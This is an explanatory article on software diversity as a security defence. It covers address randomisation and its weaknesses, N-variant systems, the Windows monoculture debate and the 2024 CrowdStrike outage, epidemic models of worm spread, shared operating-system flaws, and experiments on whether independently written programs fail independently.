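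Leaks are now the greater problem, because an attacker who learns an address doesn't need to guess. Suppose a function always sits 300,000 bytes after the start of its library. If a bug reveals the function's address, the attacker can subtract 300,000 to find the start of the library, then calculate the address of everything else in it. Using more random bits doesn't prevent this. The experiment in *The Predictable Unpredictable* confirmed that disclosed addresses removed the protection completely.

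*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that if a tool moves smaller pieces separately, one leaked address no longer reveals all the others. But Shacham and colleagues found practical difficulties with shuffling the functions in a library. Programs save memory by sharing one copy of a library, which they can't easily do if each needs the functions in a different order. Shuffling also doesn't make a single function's address harder to guess, and an attacker may need only one.

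Attackers can sometimes learn a layout without finding a bug that reveals it. They can use a side channel, an indirect clue to what a computer is doing, such as how long an operation takes. *AVX Timing Side-Channel Attacks against Address Space Layout Randomization* (2023) describes an attack that timed certain processor instructions and located the core of Windows 10 in 60 milliseconds on average, removing 18 bits of randomness. Such an attack requires running code on the target machine, but other attacks have worked remotely. *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* (2026) cites a 2014 study in which timing measurements alone uniquely identified up to 60% of the diversified functions in libc.

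Changing the layout often is more useful against leaks than against guessing, because it can make leaked information out of date before the attacker uses it. This is the idea behind moving-target defence, in which the owner repeatedly changes some part of a system's configuration, such as its memory layout, network addresses or platform. How much protection this gives depends on whether the changes come faster than the attacks. Hourly changes would do little to stop an attacker who can find a layout in 60 milliseconds and use it immediately.

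### Two variants with no secret between them

*N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) proposed a way to use diversity without any secret. The researchers ran two or more variants of a program side by side as a single server, rather than giving different machines different layouts. One component copies every input to all the variants, and a monitor compares what they do. The variants behave identically on normal input, but they are built so that a given class of attack cannot succeed on all of them at once. If the variants diverge, the monitor stops them and restarts them in a clean state.

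In the first design, one variant uses only memory addresses that begin with a 0 and the other uses only addresses that begin with a 1. An attacker who wants to overwrite a particular location has to supply its full address, and both variants receive the same input. An address that begins with a 0 may work in the first variant, but it does not exist in the second, which crashes, and the reverse happens with an address that begins with a 1. The monitor then stops the server before it sends a reply. Even an attacker who knows all of this in advance cannot choose an address that is valid in both variants.

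The two variants differ in a single bit. If one machine kept that bit secret, an attacker would guess it correctly half the time, but when both variants run together, the attack always makes one of them fail. The second design applies the same principle to instructions. A tool puts the tag 10101010 before every instruction in one variant and 01010101 before every one in the other. The computer checks and removes the tags as the program runs. An attacker who inserts instructions can include either tag, but not both in the same place.

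To show that a design catches every attack in a class, Cox and colleagues require two properties:

- Normal equivalence: as long as nothing has gone wrong, all variants are in matching states.
- Detection: any input that compromises one variant puts another into a state that the monitor recognises as an alarm.

They argued informally that their variants have both properties, since a full proof is rarely feasible for real software. Their prototype compared the variants at every system call, which is a request to the operating system to do something such as read a file or send data. It carried out shared operations, such as reading a file, only once and gave both variants the result.

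They measured the cost with Apache serving static web pages:

| | Ordinary Apache | Two variants, separate addresses | Two variants, instruction tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time, light load | 2.35 ms | 2.77 ms | 3.02 ms |
| Response time, heavy load | 17.65 ms | 34.20 ms | 48.30 ms |
| Data served per second, heavy load | 9.70 MB | 5.06 MB | 3.55 MB |

Under light load, the address design added only about 18% to the response time, because the server spent most of its time waiting for input and output. Under heavy load, the processor became the bottleneck. It had to do every computation twice, so the server delivered only about half as much data.

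Each design catches only the attacks it was built for. Separate addresses do not stop an attack that overwrites the data next to a buffer, since that attack does not use an address. They can also miss an attack that changes only the last part of an existing address, leaving the first bit unchanged. Instruction tags do not stop return-to-libc, because the library's instructions already carry the right tags. A designer cannot simply build both differences into the same two variants, because covering each class of attack requires a pair of variants that differ only in the relevant way. Covering n classes this way takes n + 1 variants, and the amount of computation grows accordingly.

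The monitor can also raise false alarms. If a program runs several tasks at once, the two variants may do them in different orders and appear to diverge. An attacker who cannot take over the server may still be able to make it restart repeatedly. Cox and colleagues counted this as a success because they considered an interruption better than a break-in.

Later designs use this idea against accidental faults. *Divergent Multi-Version Execution (DME)* (2026) places copies of a program at different addresses, so that the same disturbance sends them to different instructions. It then compares the paths they take. One implementation runs on a controller with 8 kilobytes of memory.

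### Errors of logic stay the same in every copy

None of these methods fixes a mistake in what the program does. If an online shop's program shows an order when given its number, without checking who is asking, anyone can read other people's orders by changing the number. The request contains no memory address or inserted instructions, so it works however each machine is randomised. An N-variant server would not detect it either, because both variants would return the same order and the monitor would find no difference.

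This follows from the way automated diversity works. The tool has to preserve everything the source code specifies, including the mistake. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that many exploitable holes lie entirely within the program's defined behaviour. A tool can protect only against attacks that depend on details it is free to change, so it cannot stop attacks that use stolen passwords or badly chosen permissions. Separately written programs might not share a mistake of this kind, though they cost far more to produce.

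### How widely people use these methods

Basic ASLR is now routine. According to EPFL, OpenBSD was the first mainstream operating system to turn it on by default, and Microsoft announced in 2006 that it would add it to Windows Vista. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) described this as creating diversity within a single operating system. Song, Zhang and Yan (*NDSS 2025*) call ASLR one of the most prominently deployed defences against memory attacks, but also catalogue how hardware side channels defeat it.

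Unikernels still often leave out ASLR, according to *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization* (Wollman and Hastings, 2026). A unikernel combines one application with just enough of an operating system to run it, often in a cloud data centre. Wollman and Hastings studied one called OSv and found that separate copies had nearly identical memory layouts, so an attack on one was easier to repeat on the others. They randomised the positions of the application and its stacks with small changes to the code that manages memory and loads programs.

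More ambitious kinds of diversity remain rare. Tools exist that build a different program from each random seed. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) describes one called Multicompiler, which can shuffle functions, rearrange the stack and insert instructions that do nothing, much as Forrest and colleagues suggested. But Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, write that four obstacles keep software diversification and moving-target defence from wide use:

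- The changes may have to happen within seconds, which is too fast for people to manage.
- Few people have the necessary knowledge of compilers, operating systems or networks.
- A scheme designed for one system rarely suits another.
- Nobody has a general method for deciding what to vary, how often and at what cost.

ASLR avoids most of these obstacles because the operating system applies it whenever a program starts, leaving the program's developers little to do. This fits Forrest and colleagues' prediction that late changes would take the least effort. Ciocarlie and colleagues suggest that AI agents could make the other methods practical by analysing a system, generating variants and scheduling the changes. They base this on what agents can already do and report no trial. An agent that rewrote programs would also have to preserve their behaviour. Multicompiler and ASLR do this by making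 only a few well-understood kinds of change.

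## Does a mix of systems limit the damage of an attack?

A tool that rearranges one program leaves the program's mistakes in every copy. To protect against those mistakes, an owner has to run programs that different people wrote, which usually means buying different products, such as Windows for some machines and Linux for others. Security specialists have argued for more than twenty years about whether the protection is worth the cost.

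### The case against a Windows monoculture

The argument became prominent in September 2003, when *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) called the dominance of Microsoft's software a danger to society. The report cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, was a trade group that had long criticised Microsoft.

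Geer and colleagues wrote that an attack on computers can threaten a whole society in two ways. It can hit a unique and indispensable target, such as an airport's flight control, which a country can protect by concentrating skilled people and money on it. Or it can cascade, with each captured machine attacking others. Cascades are most likely among ordinary users, whose computers grow more powerful every year while the average user's skill falls. They also spread most easily when machines are alike, because a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, then relies on few guesses about its next target. Spare machines with the same flaw fall to the same attack, so Geer and colleagues concluded that only a mix of different systems protects against a cascade.

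Its authors also explained why customers stayed with Windows. People needed Microsoft Office to exchange documents with everyone else who used it, and Microsoft had tied Office and its browser so closely to Windows that rivals could not easily replace any one part. The report's main recommendations followed from this:

- Governments should not let any operating system exceed 50% of the installed machines in a critical industry or in government itself.
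- Microsoft should publish the specifications that other companies need to make compatible products.
- Microsoft should have to offer Office on Linux and Mac computers with the same features, or document its protocols so that others could write alternatives.

They saw little point in splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, since that would create two monopolies.

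Geer was chief technology officer of @Stake, a security firm that did business with Microsoft, and he lost his job the day after the report appeared. According to InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the firm said it had not approved the report. Geer told the same outlet that a monoculture of Linux would be just as bad.

Installing repairs promptly might also have limited the damage in one of the report's own examples. Microsoft had been offering a repair for the flaw for six months when the Slammer worm struck. Geer and colleagues replied that many owners would never keep up with repairs, which in 2003 were arriving every six days. Some users didn't understand them, and operators of critical systems were afraid to install them without long testing. Automatic updates remove much of this delay, but they can also deliver a mistake to every machine at once.

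### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike is a security company whose Falcon sensor monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early so that it can catch malicious software that loads before ordinary programs. If that part fails, the whole computer crashes.

On 19 July 2024 the company sent Windows sensors a file of new detection rules. It did so at 04:09 UTC and withdrew the file at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes the file reached millions of machines and crashed them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crashes to a miscount:

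1. The definition of one type of rule listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. The tests and the first rules of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read it.
3. One of the new rules required a particular value in the 21st field. The program that checks new rules approved it, because it relied on the definition and also expected 21 values.
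4. When sensors applied the rule, they read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The disruption was still broad because many businesses that run critical services use CrowdStrike. The damage that a product's failure can do therefore depends less on its share of the world's computers than on its share of the machines that do a particular job.

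The outage partly supports a limit on the share of machines that run any one operating system. Mac and Linux machines kept working, so an airline that ran half its desks on them would have kept those desks open. But Windows machines with another company's security software also kept working, so an organisation could have limited the damage by mixing security products without changing its operating systems. A 50% limit on Windows would not have helped if a similar mistake had occurred in a component that all the organisation's systems shared.

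Withdrawing the file did not revive machines that had already crashed. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, staff had to apply a workaround to each Windows computer by hand unless they could automate it. Microsoft had more than 5,000 support engineers working around the clock and released a recovery tool (Microsoft, 2024). By 29 July, about 99% as many sensors were online as before the update. Uniformity helped the recovery because the same repair worked on every machine.

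CrowdStrike has since added checks on the number of fields and now releases new rules in stages, first to a small group of machines and then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. Staged release makes machines differ for a while and costs much less than maintaining two products, but it works only against mistakes that cause trouble soon after release. CrowdStrike was already releasing new versions of the sensor in stages, and one released in February 2024 contained the miscount. The miscount caused no trouble for almost five months because no rule had yet used the 21st field.

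### The same average loss, spread differently

As the example of the thousand servers showed, splitting machines among independent systems makes total loss much rarer and smaller losses more frequent, but leaves the average loss unchanged. Suppose that a million machines run either one system or ten in equal numbers, and that each system has an independent 10% chance a year of a flaw that disables all its machines. The expected loss is 100,000 machines a year either way, but the distribution differs:

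| Machines lost in a year | Chance with one system | Chance with ten systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 34.9% |
| 100,000 | – | 38.7% |
| 200,000 | – | 19.4% |
| 300,000 | – | 5.7% |
| 400,000 to 900,000 | – | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | one in ten billion |

The owners can benefit from splitting their machines among ten systems only if they have spare capacity. A service that can run on 700,000 machines fails in 10% of years with one system and in about 1.3% with ten. If the service needs 950,000 machines, losing any one of the ten systems stops it, so splitting the machines raises its yearly chance of failure from 10% to 65%.

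Diversity helps when the machines that survive an attack can keep working. As with the thousand servers, it does harm if every machine holds the same secret, such as a customer database, because a breach of any one machine exposes it. The owners would do better to keep the database on fewer machines.

The figure of one in ten billion is correct only if the ten systems fail independently. If they all contain the same networking library, and that library has a one in a thousand chance each year of a disabling flaw, the chance of losing every machine is about one in a thousand, ten million times higher than the figure in the table. Adding an eleventh system with the same library would barely change it. Even products that share no code may share mistakes, since experiments have found that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

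### How a mix slows a worm

The table assumes that a flaw disables every affected machine at once, which is roughly what a bad update does. But a worm has to spread from one machine to the next, so a mix of systems can stop it.

In epidemiology, the reproduction number, R, is the average number of people that one infected person infects when almost everyone is still susceptible. For a worm, R is the average number of machines that one infected machine infects before its owner cleans it. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

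Suppose the machines run m variants in equal numbers, mixed at random, and the worm can infect only one variant. One in m of the machines it reaches is vulnerable, so each infected machine infects R/m others on average. If R is 4, one infected machine in a monoculture leads to 4 more, then 16, then 64. With five variants, the reproduction number is 4/5 = 0.8, so one infected machine leads to 0.8 more on average, then 0.64, then 0.512. The whole outbreak averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 machines, however large the population is.

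A standard epidemic formula gives the eventual size of outbreaks that do take hold. If z is the share of the vulnerable variant's machines that the worm eventually infects, then

z = 1 − e^(−Rz/m).

Dividing z by m gives the share of all machines:

| Equal variants | Reproduction number (R = 4) | Machines infected in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 15% |
| 4 | 1 | almost none |
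| 5 | 0.8 | almost none |

Adding a second variant more than halves the damage, because it protects the machines that run it and slows the worm's spread among the others. With four variants, the worm can no longer sustain itself.

These results depend on a modest R. A worm that can send itself to any address on the Internet may reach far more than four vulnerable machines before anyone reacts. If R is 100, ten variants reduce it only to 10, and the worm will still infect nearly every machine running the variant it attacks. The worm would die out only if there were more than a hundred variants.

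Unequal shares weaken the protection too. An attacker will normally choose the most common variant, and if that variant runs on a share s of the machines, the reproduction number is R × s. Geer and colleagues believed that their 50% limit would make the risk of monoculture moot. In this model, the limit stops a worm only if its R is below 2. A worm with an R of 4 would still have a reproduction number of 2 and would keep spreading.

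Clustering similarly weakens the protection that a mix provides. Organisations rarely mix their machines at random, and an accounts department is likely to have one kind of computer throughout. Spread depends on the share of the machines contacted by an infected machine that run the same variant. If half of them do, an R of 4 becomes 2, even when the variant makes up only a fifth of the whole population. The worm then spreads through the department, although it may not spread easily beyond it.

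Attackers can also write a worm that infects several variants. If it infects k of the m variants, its reproduction number is R × k/m, so with five variants and an R of 4, infecting a second variant raises the number from 0.8 to 1.6. Nimda, which Geer and colleagues cite, could spread through any of five separate flaws. The extra work may not deter a determined attacker. Cowan (2003), one of StackGuard's developers, warned on the Bugtraq mailing list that an intelligent adversary can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of defeating one, while the defender also spends about twice as much to run them. Random faults don't adapt as attackers do, so engineers' good experience with mixed systems in fault tolerance doesn't automatically carry over to security.

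### Choosing which machine runs which variant

If random mixing helps, careful placement ought to help more. Researchers usually treat placement as graph colouring, the mathematical problem of colouring every point in a network so that no two connected points match. The survey *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that the colours stand for software variants. If no machine can contact another with the same variant, a worm that works on only one variant cannot spread.

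In *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, O'Donnell and Sethu designed algorithms that assign variants in this way. They simulated attacks on a network reconstructed from their institution's e-mail logs and found that combinations of several assignment strategies withstood attack better than any single one. O'Donnell and Sethu (2005) later used the epidemic threshold, which indicates how contagious an attack must be to keep spreading. On one real Internet topology and one random network, even assigning variants at random raised the threshold, and assigning them by algorithm raised it further.

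Colouring is useful only where each machine contacts a limited set of others, as people do by e-mail. Six machines that all contact one another need six variants, and on the open Internet a worm can try any address. According to the survey, researchers have mostly studied fixed networks, so nobody has fully shown that colouring works when connections keep changing. *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks* (2020) changes the connections between machines rather than the variants they run, while trying to keep as many machines connected as possible.

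The best placement also depends on what the owner wants to protect. *Increasing Network Resiliency by Optimally Assigning Diverse Variants to Routing Nodes* (Newell, Obenshain and colleagues, 2015) shows how to calculate the best assignment of a few variants to routers, the machines that pass messages through a network, in networks of medium size. This assignment may differ from the one colouring gives. Suppose two offices are linked by two separate routes, each with two routers, and the owner has two variants, A and B. Colouring would put one A and one B on each route so that no neighbours match, but then a flaw in A would break both routes. If the owner instead puts two A routers on one route and two B routers on the other, neighbours match, but a flaw in A leaves the second route open.

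### How many flaws do operating systems share?

All these calculations assume that a flaw in one product is absent from the others. *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) tests this assumption for operating systems, using the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which lists the products each reported flaw affects. The paper covers 2,270 flaws from 1994 to 2011 in eleven systems of the BSD, Solaris, Linux and Windows families, after excluding vague, disputed and duplicate entries.

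They counted the flaws that each of the 55 possible pairs shared, for several server setups. The table shows some pairs for a full installation and for an isolated server. The isolated server has none of the bundled applications and is in a locked room with remote logins switched off, so an attacker can reach it only by sending it data over the network.

| Pair | Shared flaws, full installation | Shared flaws, isolated server |
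|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 282 | 40 |
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 265 | 85 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 57 | 33 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 17 | 6 |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 2 | 2 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 0 | 0 |

Common ancestry mostly explains which operating systems share flaws. Of the 334 flaws in Windows 2008, 282 (84%) also affected Windows 2003, from which it had inherited much of its code. Of OpenBSD's 153 flaws, only two also affected Windows 2003. A company that replaces half its Windows 2003 servers with Windows 2008 therefore gains very little diversity. Removing applications and closing off access also greatly reduced the number of shared flaws, although those steps are worth taking on a uniform network too.

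On isolated servers, only seven flaws affected four or more of the eleven operating systems, and only one affected six. That one was in the systems' implementations of TCP, the protocol that manages connections on the Internet, and it let an attacker disrupt a machine but not take it over. Another flaw affected three Linux and two Windows systems through DNS, the service that turns website names into addresses. Garcia and colleagues concluded from it that running the same server software on every operating system is unwise.

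Garcia and colleagues' counts also fit badly with the estimate in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's systems would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing systems. Geer and colleagues reached this figure by assuming that flaws grow with the square of the amount of code, without counting any flaws. Garcia and colleagues found 495 flaws in Windows 2000 and 444 in Red Hat. The comparison is rough, because the Red Hat figure covers many releases and researchers look harder at some products than others, but it gives no sign of a fifteenfold difference. As Geer's remark about Linux implies, the case for mixing systems does not depend on Windows being unusually bad.

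The low numbers of shared flaws are encouraging but not conclusive. When the database lists two systems under one flaw, it isn't clear whether anyone confirmed the flaw in both, or checked a third. Some flaws in shared components may be listed under the component's name instead of the operating system's, in which case Garcia and colleagues would have missed them. They also cite an analysis of 2,356 warnings from the US government's computer emergency team, which found that 21% of the flaws affected more than one vendor. That analysis covered all kinds of products, so it doesn't contradict theirs, but it suggests that operating systems may share fewer flaws than other software. A count of flaws is also a poor measure of risk when an attacker needs only one serious shared flaw.

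### Replicas that outvote an intruder

Garcia and colleagues were interested in intrusion-tolerant systems, for which diversity is essential. Such a system runs the same service on several servers, called replicas, and combines their answers so that the result is correct even if an attacker controls some of them. It usually needs at least 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f compromised ones.

The reason is that a compromised replica may either stay silent or lie. With n replicas, the system can't wait for more than n − f answers, because the last f might never come. But the missing replicas may be honest ones that are merely slow, in which case all f compromised replicas are among those that answered. The honest answers then number n − 2f, and they must outnumber the f false ones:

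n − 2f > f, so n > 3f.

To tolerate one compromised replica, the system needs four. It acts on three answers, at most one of which is false.

This guarantee doesn't help if the attacker can compromise two replicas as easily as one. When all four replicas are identical, the attacker has to find one unknown flaw, which may take months, and can then quickly repeat the attack on the others. If the replicas share no flaws, the attacker has to find f + 1 different flaws, and somebody may fix the first before the attacker finds the last.

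Garcia and colleagues tested whether an owner could pick good combinations in advance. They chose sets of four operating systems using flaw reports from 2000 to 2009, then checked them against reports from 2010 and 2011. For full installations, the set with the longest records was OpenBSD, Solaris, Debian and Windows 2003. It had two shared flaws in the later period, each affecting two of the four systems. The corresponding set for isolated servers, with NetBSD in place of OpenBSD, had none. The test was not demanding, since OpenBSD had only six reported flaws in those two years, but the combinations chosen from past reports did remain diverse.

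A system large enough to tolerate four compromised replicas needs thirteen replicas in total, but there are not thirteen suitable operating systems from separate families. Garcia and colleagues therefore looked at different releases of the same system. Among 17 releases of Debian and Red Hat, 85% of the 136 possible pairs had no flaw in common in the database. This result is probably too favourable, because older releases may not run on current hardware and the database sometimes fails to list obsolete versions that a flaw affects.

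### What diversity costs

In *Monoculture* (2003), a pair of short essays by Geer and Dave Aucsmith, Aucsmith replied to Geer that businesses have good reasons to standardise. One kind of computer is cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and a company that has written its own applications would have to rewrite them for each new system. He pointed out that an airline does not buy as many types of aircraft as possible to guard against a design defect grounding one of them. He added that computers already vary in their defences, such as antivirus software and firewalls, while sharing the interfaces that let them work together.

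These costs are real, but a company that saves money by standardising does not bear all the harm when its machines attack other people's. Geer and colleagues regarded this as a market failure and a reason for governments to step in. Aucsmith's point about defences looks weaker since the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, because the sensor that caused it was itself a defence, shared by many businesses.

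Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, told businesses in 2003 that they would have to deal with the security problems of every system they bought. According to InternetNews, he noted that 16 of the previous year's 29 official security advisories involved Linux or other open-source products. He expected any alternative to attract attackers once it became popular. His argument is a good reason not to expect fewer incidents from a mix. In the example of the million machines, a mix made incidents more frequent and left the average loss unchanged, even without any extra cost. It helped by making the largest losses rarer, and Gartenberg's argument does not apply to that benefit.

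Bruce Schneier co-wrote *CyberInsecurity* with six others. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still considered monocultures dangerous but found three faults in the original argument.

Schneier thought that the case against software monoculture exaggerated how alike computers are. Two machines with the same operating system may have different firewalls, settings, antivirus programs and updates. He credited such differences with limiting the Storm worm, which infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims. They probably helped, but we can't tell from the low infection rate which differences protected the other machines, or how many machines the worm ever reached. Such differences give less protection against a file that arrives from a trusted supplier, as the CrowdStrike update did.

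He also thought that it understated how much expertise a mix of systems requires. One system secured by experts may be much safer than two run by less expert staff. Suppose a company divides its machines between two independent systems, and each system's yearly chance of a disabling flaw doubles from 10% to 20% because the staff must look after both. The average loss doubles. The chance of losing some machines rises from 10% to 36% (1 − 0.8²), while the chance of losing them all falls from 10% to 4% (0.2²). Total loss would remain less likely than with one system until each system's risk reached about 32% (0.32² is roughly 10%). Whether the division is worthwhile depends on how much worse a total loss is than a partial one. It might be for a company that could not survive a total loss, but for most others Schneier's advice to concentrate on one system seems sound.

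Schneier's remaining criticism was that two or three products provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties that farmers grow in South America. He is largely right about worms, since two variants stop only a worm whose R is below 2. He is too pessimistic about accidental failures. If two independent systems each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, both will fail in only 1% of years, and three such systems will all fail in 0.1%. These figures hold only if the products are unrelated, and Garcia and colleagues' counts show how much the benefit depends on which pair the owner picks.

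He added that a network is only as secure as its weakest component, so a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its systems. This is true where one compromised machine gives access to everything else, or where every machine holds the same secret, but not for a service that can lose a tenth of its machines and keep running. An owner can sometimes make a vulnerable network able to tolerate such losses by separating its parts, so that an intruder in one cannot reach the others.

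Some sameness is unavoidable, because computers must use common protocols to communicate. In *Monoculture*, a mailing-list message sent a week after *CyberInsecurity* appeared, Bill Sommerfeld (2003) argued that shared protocols are the lesser danger, because most exploitable flaws come from mistakes in a particular program, not from the protocol it follows. He also warned against adding protocols for variety, since programmers who must implement more of them have less time to get each one right. A mix of separately written programs that follow one standard avoids that problem.

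A population can also become more diverse without any company running two systems. If one bank standardises on Windows and another on Linux, each keeps most of the savings that Aucsmith described, and a flaw in either system exposes only one bank. But if a worm gets into the first bank, every machine there is vulnerable to it, and the bank's customers may be unable to switch to the other at short notice. Neither bank can easily find out whether the other depends on the same security product or supplier, so banks with different operating systems may still fail at the same time.

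## Do independently written programs fail independently?

A mix of products protects its owner only if their programmers made different mistakes. Garcia and colleagues searched reports of flaws for shared mistakes, but an experiment can measure them directly. If many people write the same program, researchers can run every version on the same inputs and count how often several fail at once.

Most such experiments have tested N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification. All N versions run on every input, and a voting program outputs the majority answer.

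### The gain that independence would bring

Suppose each of three versions fails on a share p of inputs, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong when at least two of them fail, which happens with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If p is one in a thousand, the vote fails about three times in a million, less than 1/300 as often as a single version. With five versions, three have to fail together, so the vote fails about once in a hundred million.

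Gains of this size made the method attractive. Some advocates hoped that each version could be less reliable than a program used alone, and one proposal was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. Engineers were already using pairs of programs to detect errors. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two programs gave different results.

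### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification for part of a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 points that represent radar echoes, checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It produces 241 yes-or-no values for each input, including intermediate results.

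The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each received fifteen worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They recorded a failure if a program crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such events occurred every ten minutes, a million would cover about twenty years of use.

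Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. If they had failed independently, these failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, ten times as many:

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
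| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The excess is much greater for larger groups. If the versions failed independently, we would expect three or more to fail together on fewer than one of the million inputs, but the table shows 704 such inputs.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more versions. One common mistake was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, but it has to check for both 0° and 180°, because the angle is 0° if that point is at the end and 180° if it is in the middle. More than one student checked for only one angle. One of their programs failed 231 times. Another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed.

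Programs can share a mistake and still rarely fail on the same input. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one fail on the same input only eight times.

In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so teaching at one of them cannot explain the result. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that testing removes individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings.

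### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered these objections in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The main complaint, made by Avizienis, was that the students had worked too casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they acknowledged that the UCLA inputs might have been unusually difficult. Their best answer was to cite a NASA experiment with twenty programs, which used a development method close to the one UCLA now recommended. The team that analysed it, which included one of the critics, also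 rejected independence, so the result did not depend on Knight and Leveson's own procedure.

The critics also cited a UCLA study of six versions, in which the researchers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair among them. Knight and Leveson objected that counting identical faults does not show how often versions fail together. In their own experiment, faults in quite different parts of two programs had sometimes caused failures on the same input. They added that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms in detail, so the versions had little room to differ. Their own six-page specification described only what to compute. A detailed specification prevents misunderstandings but also makes the versions more alike, which is a difficulty with the method itself.

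One critic also disputed what counts as a failure, arguing that if most versions fail but give different wrong answers, the voter will detect the disagreement and the system will not produce a wrong result. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has failed too. Which view is right depends on what the system is used for. A railway can turn its signals red, but an aircraft in flight may have no equally safe way to stop. The distinction mattered little in this experiment, since two programs that are wrong about the same yes-or-no value must give the same answer.

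The critics were right that the programs were small and that students wrote them, though the UCLA researchers had also used students. Knight and Leveson had written that their result might not extend to other programs. They claimed only that nobody should assume independence when calculating the reliability of a system that lives depend on.

### Why separate work is not enough

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a mathematical explanation of why versions of a program fail together even if their programmers work in isolation. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain it in terms of how difficult each input is.

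Imagine all the programs that teams might write from a given specification, some more likely than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a version chosen at random from these fails on input x. An input that everyone handles correctly has θ = 0, and one that half of all versions get wrong has θ = 0.5. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take one particular input x and two versions that separate teams wrote. Neither team influenced the other, so the chance that both versions fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².
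2. In use, the input varies. The chance that both versions fail on a random input is therefore the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. This average is E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. By definition it equals E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the failure rate of an average version, so two versions would fail together with probability (E[θ])² if their failures were independent. The actual probability is (E[θ])² plus the variance of θ, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

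Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and that no version fails on the rest. A single version fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs, or one in a thousand. If versions failed independently, two of them would both fail on 0.001² of inputs, or one in a million. Under the model, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times as many.

This is because a failure is evidence about the input. Before either version runs, the second has a 0.1% chance of failing. Once the first has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the second version's chance of failing rises to 10%.

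Voting also becomes much less useful. On a hard input, at least two of three versions fail with probability 3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³ = 0.028, so the vote fails on 0.00028 of all inputs. This failure rate is between three and four times lower than a single version's. If the versions failed independently across all inputs, it would be more than 300 times lower.

Real projects rarely achieve the ideal separation that the model describes. Programmers read the same textbooks, and an error in the specification will appear in every version that follows it. Boeing decided against separately written software for the 777 partly to avoid specification errors. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the company thought that keeping the teams apart would restrict the discussions between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements.

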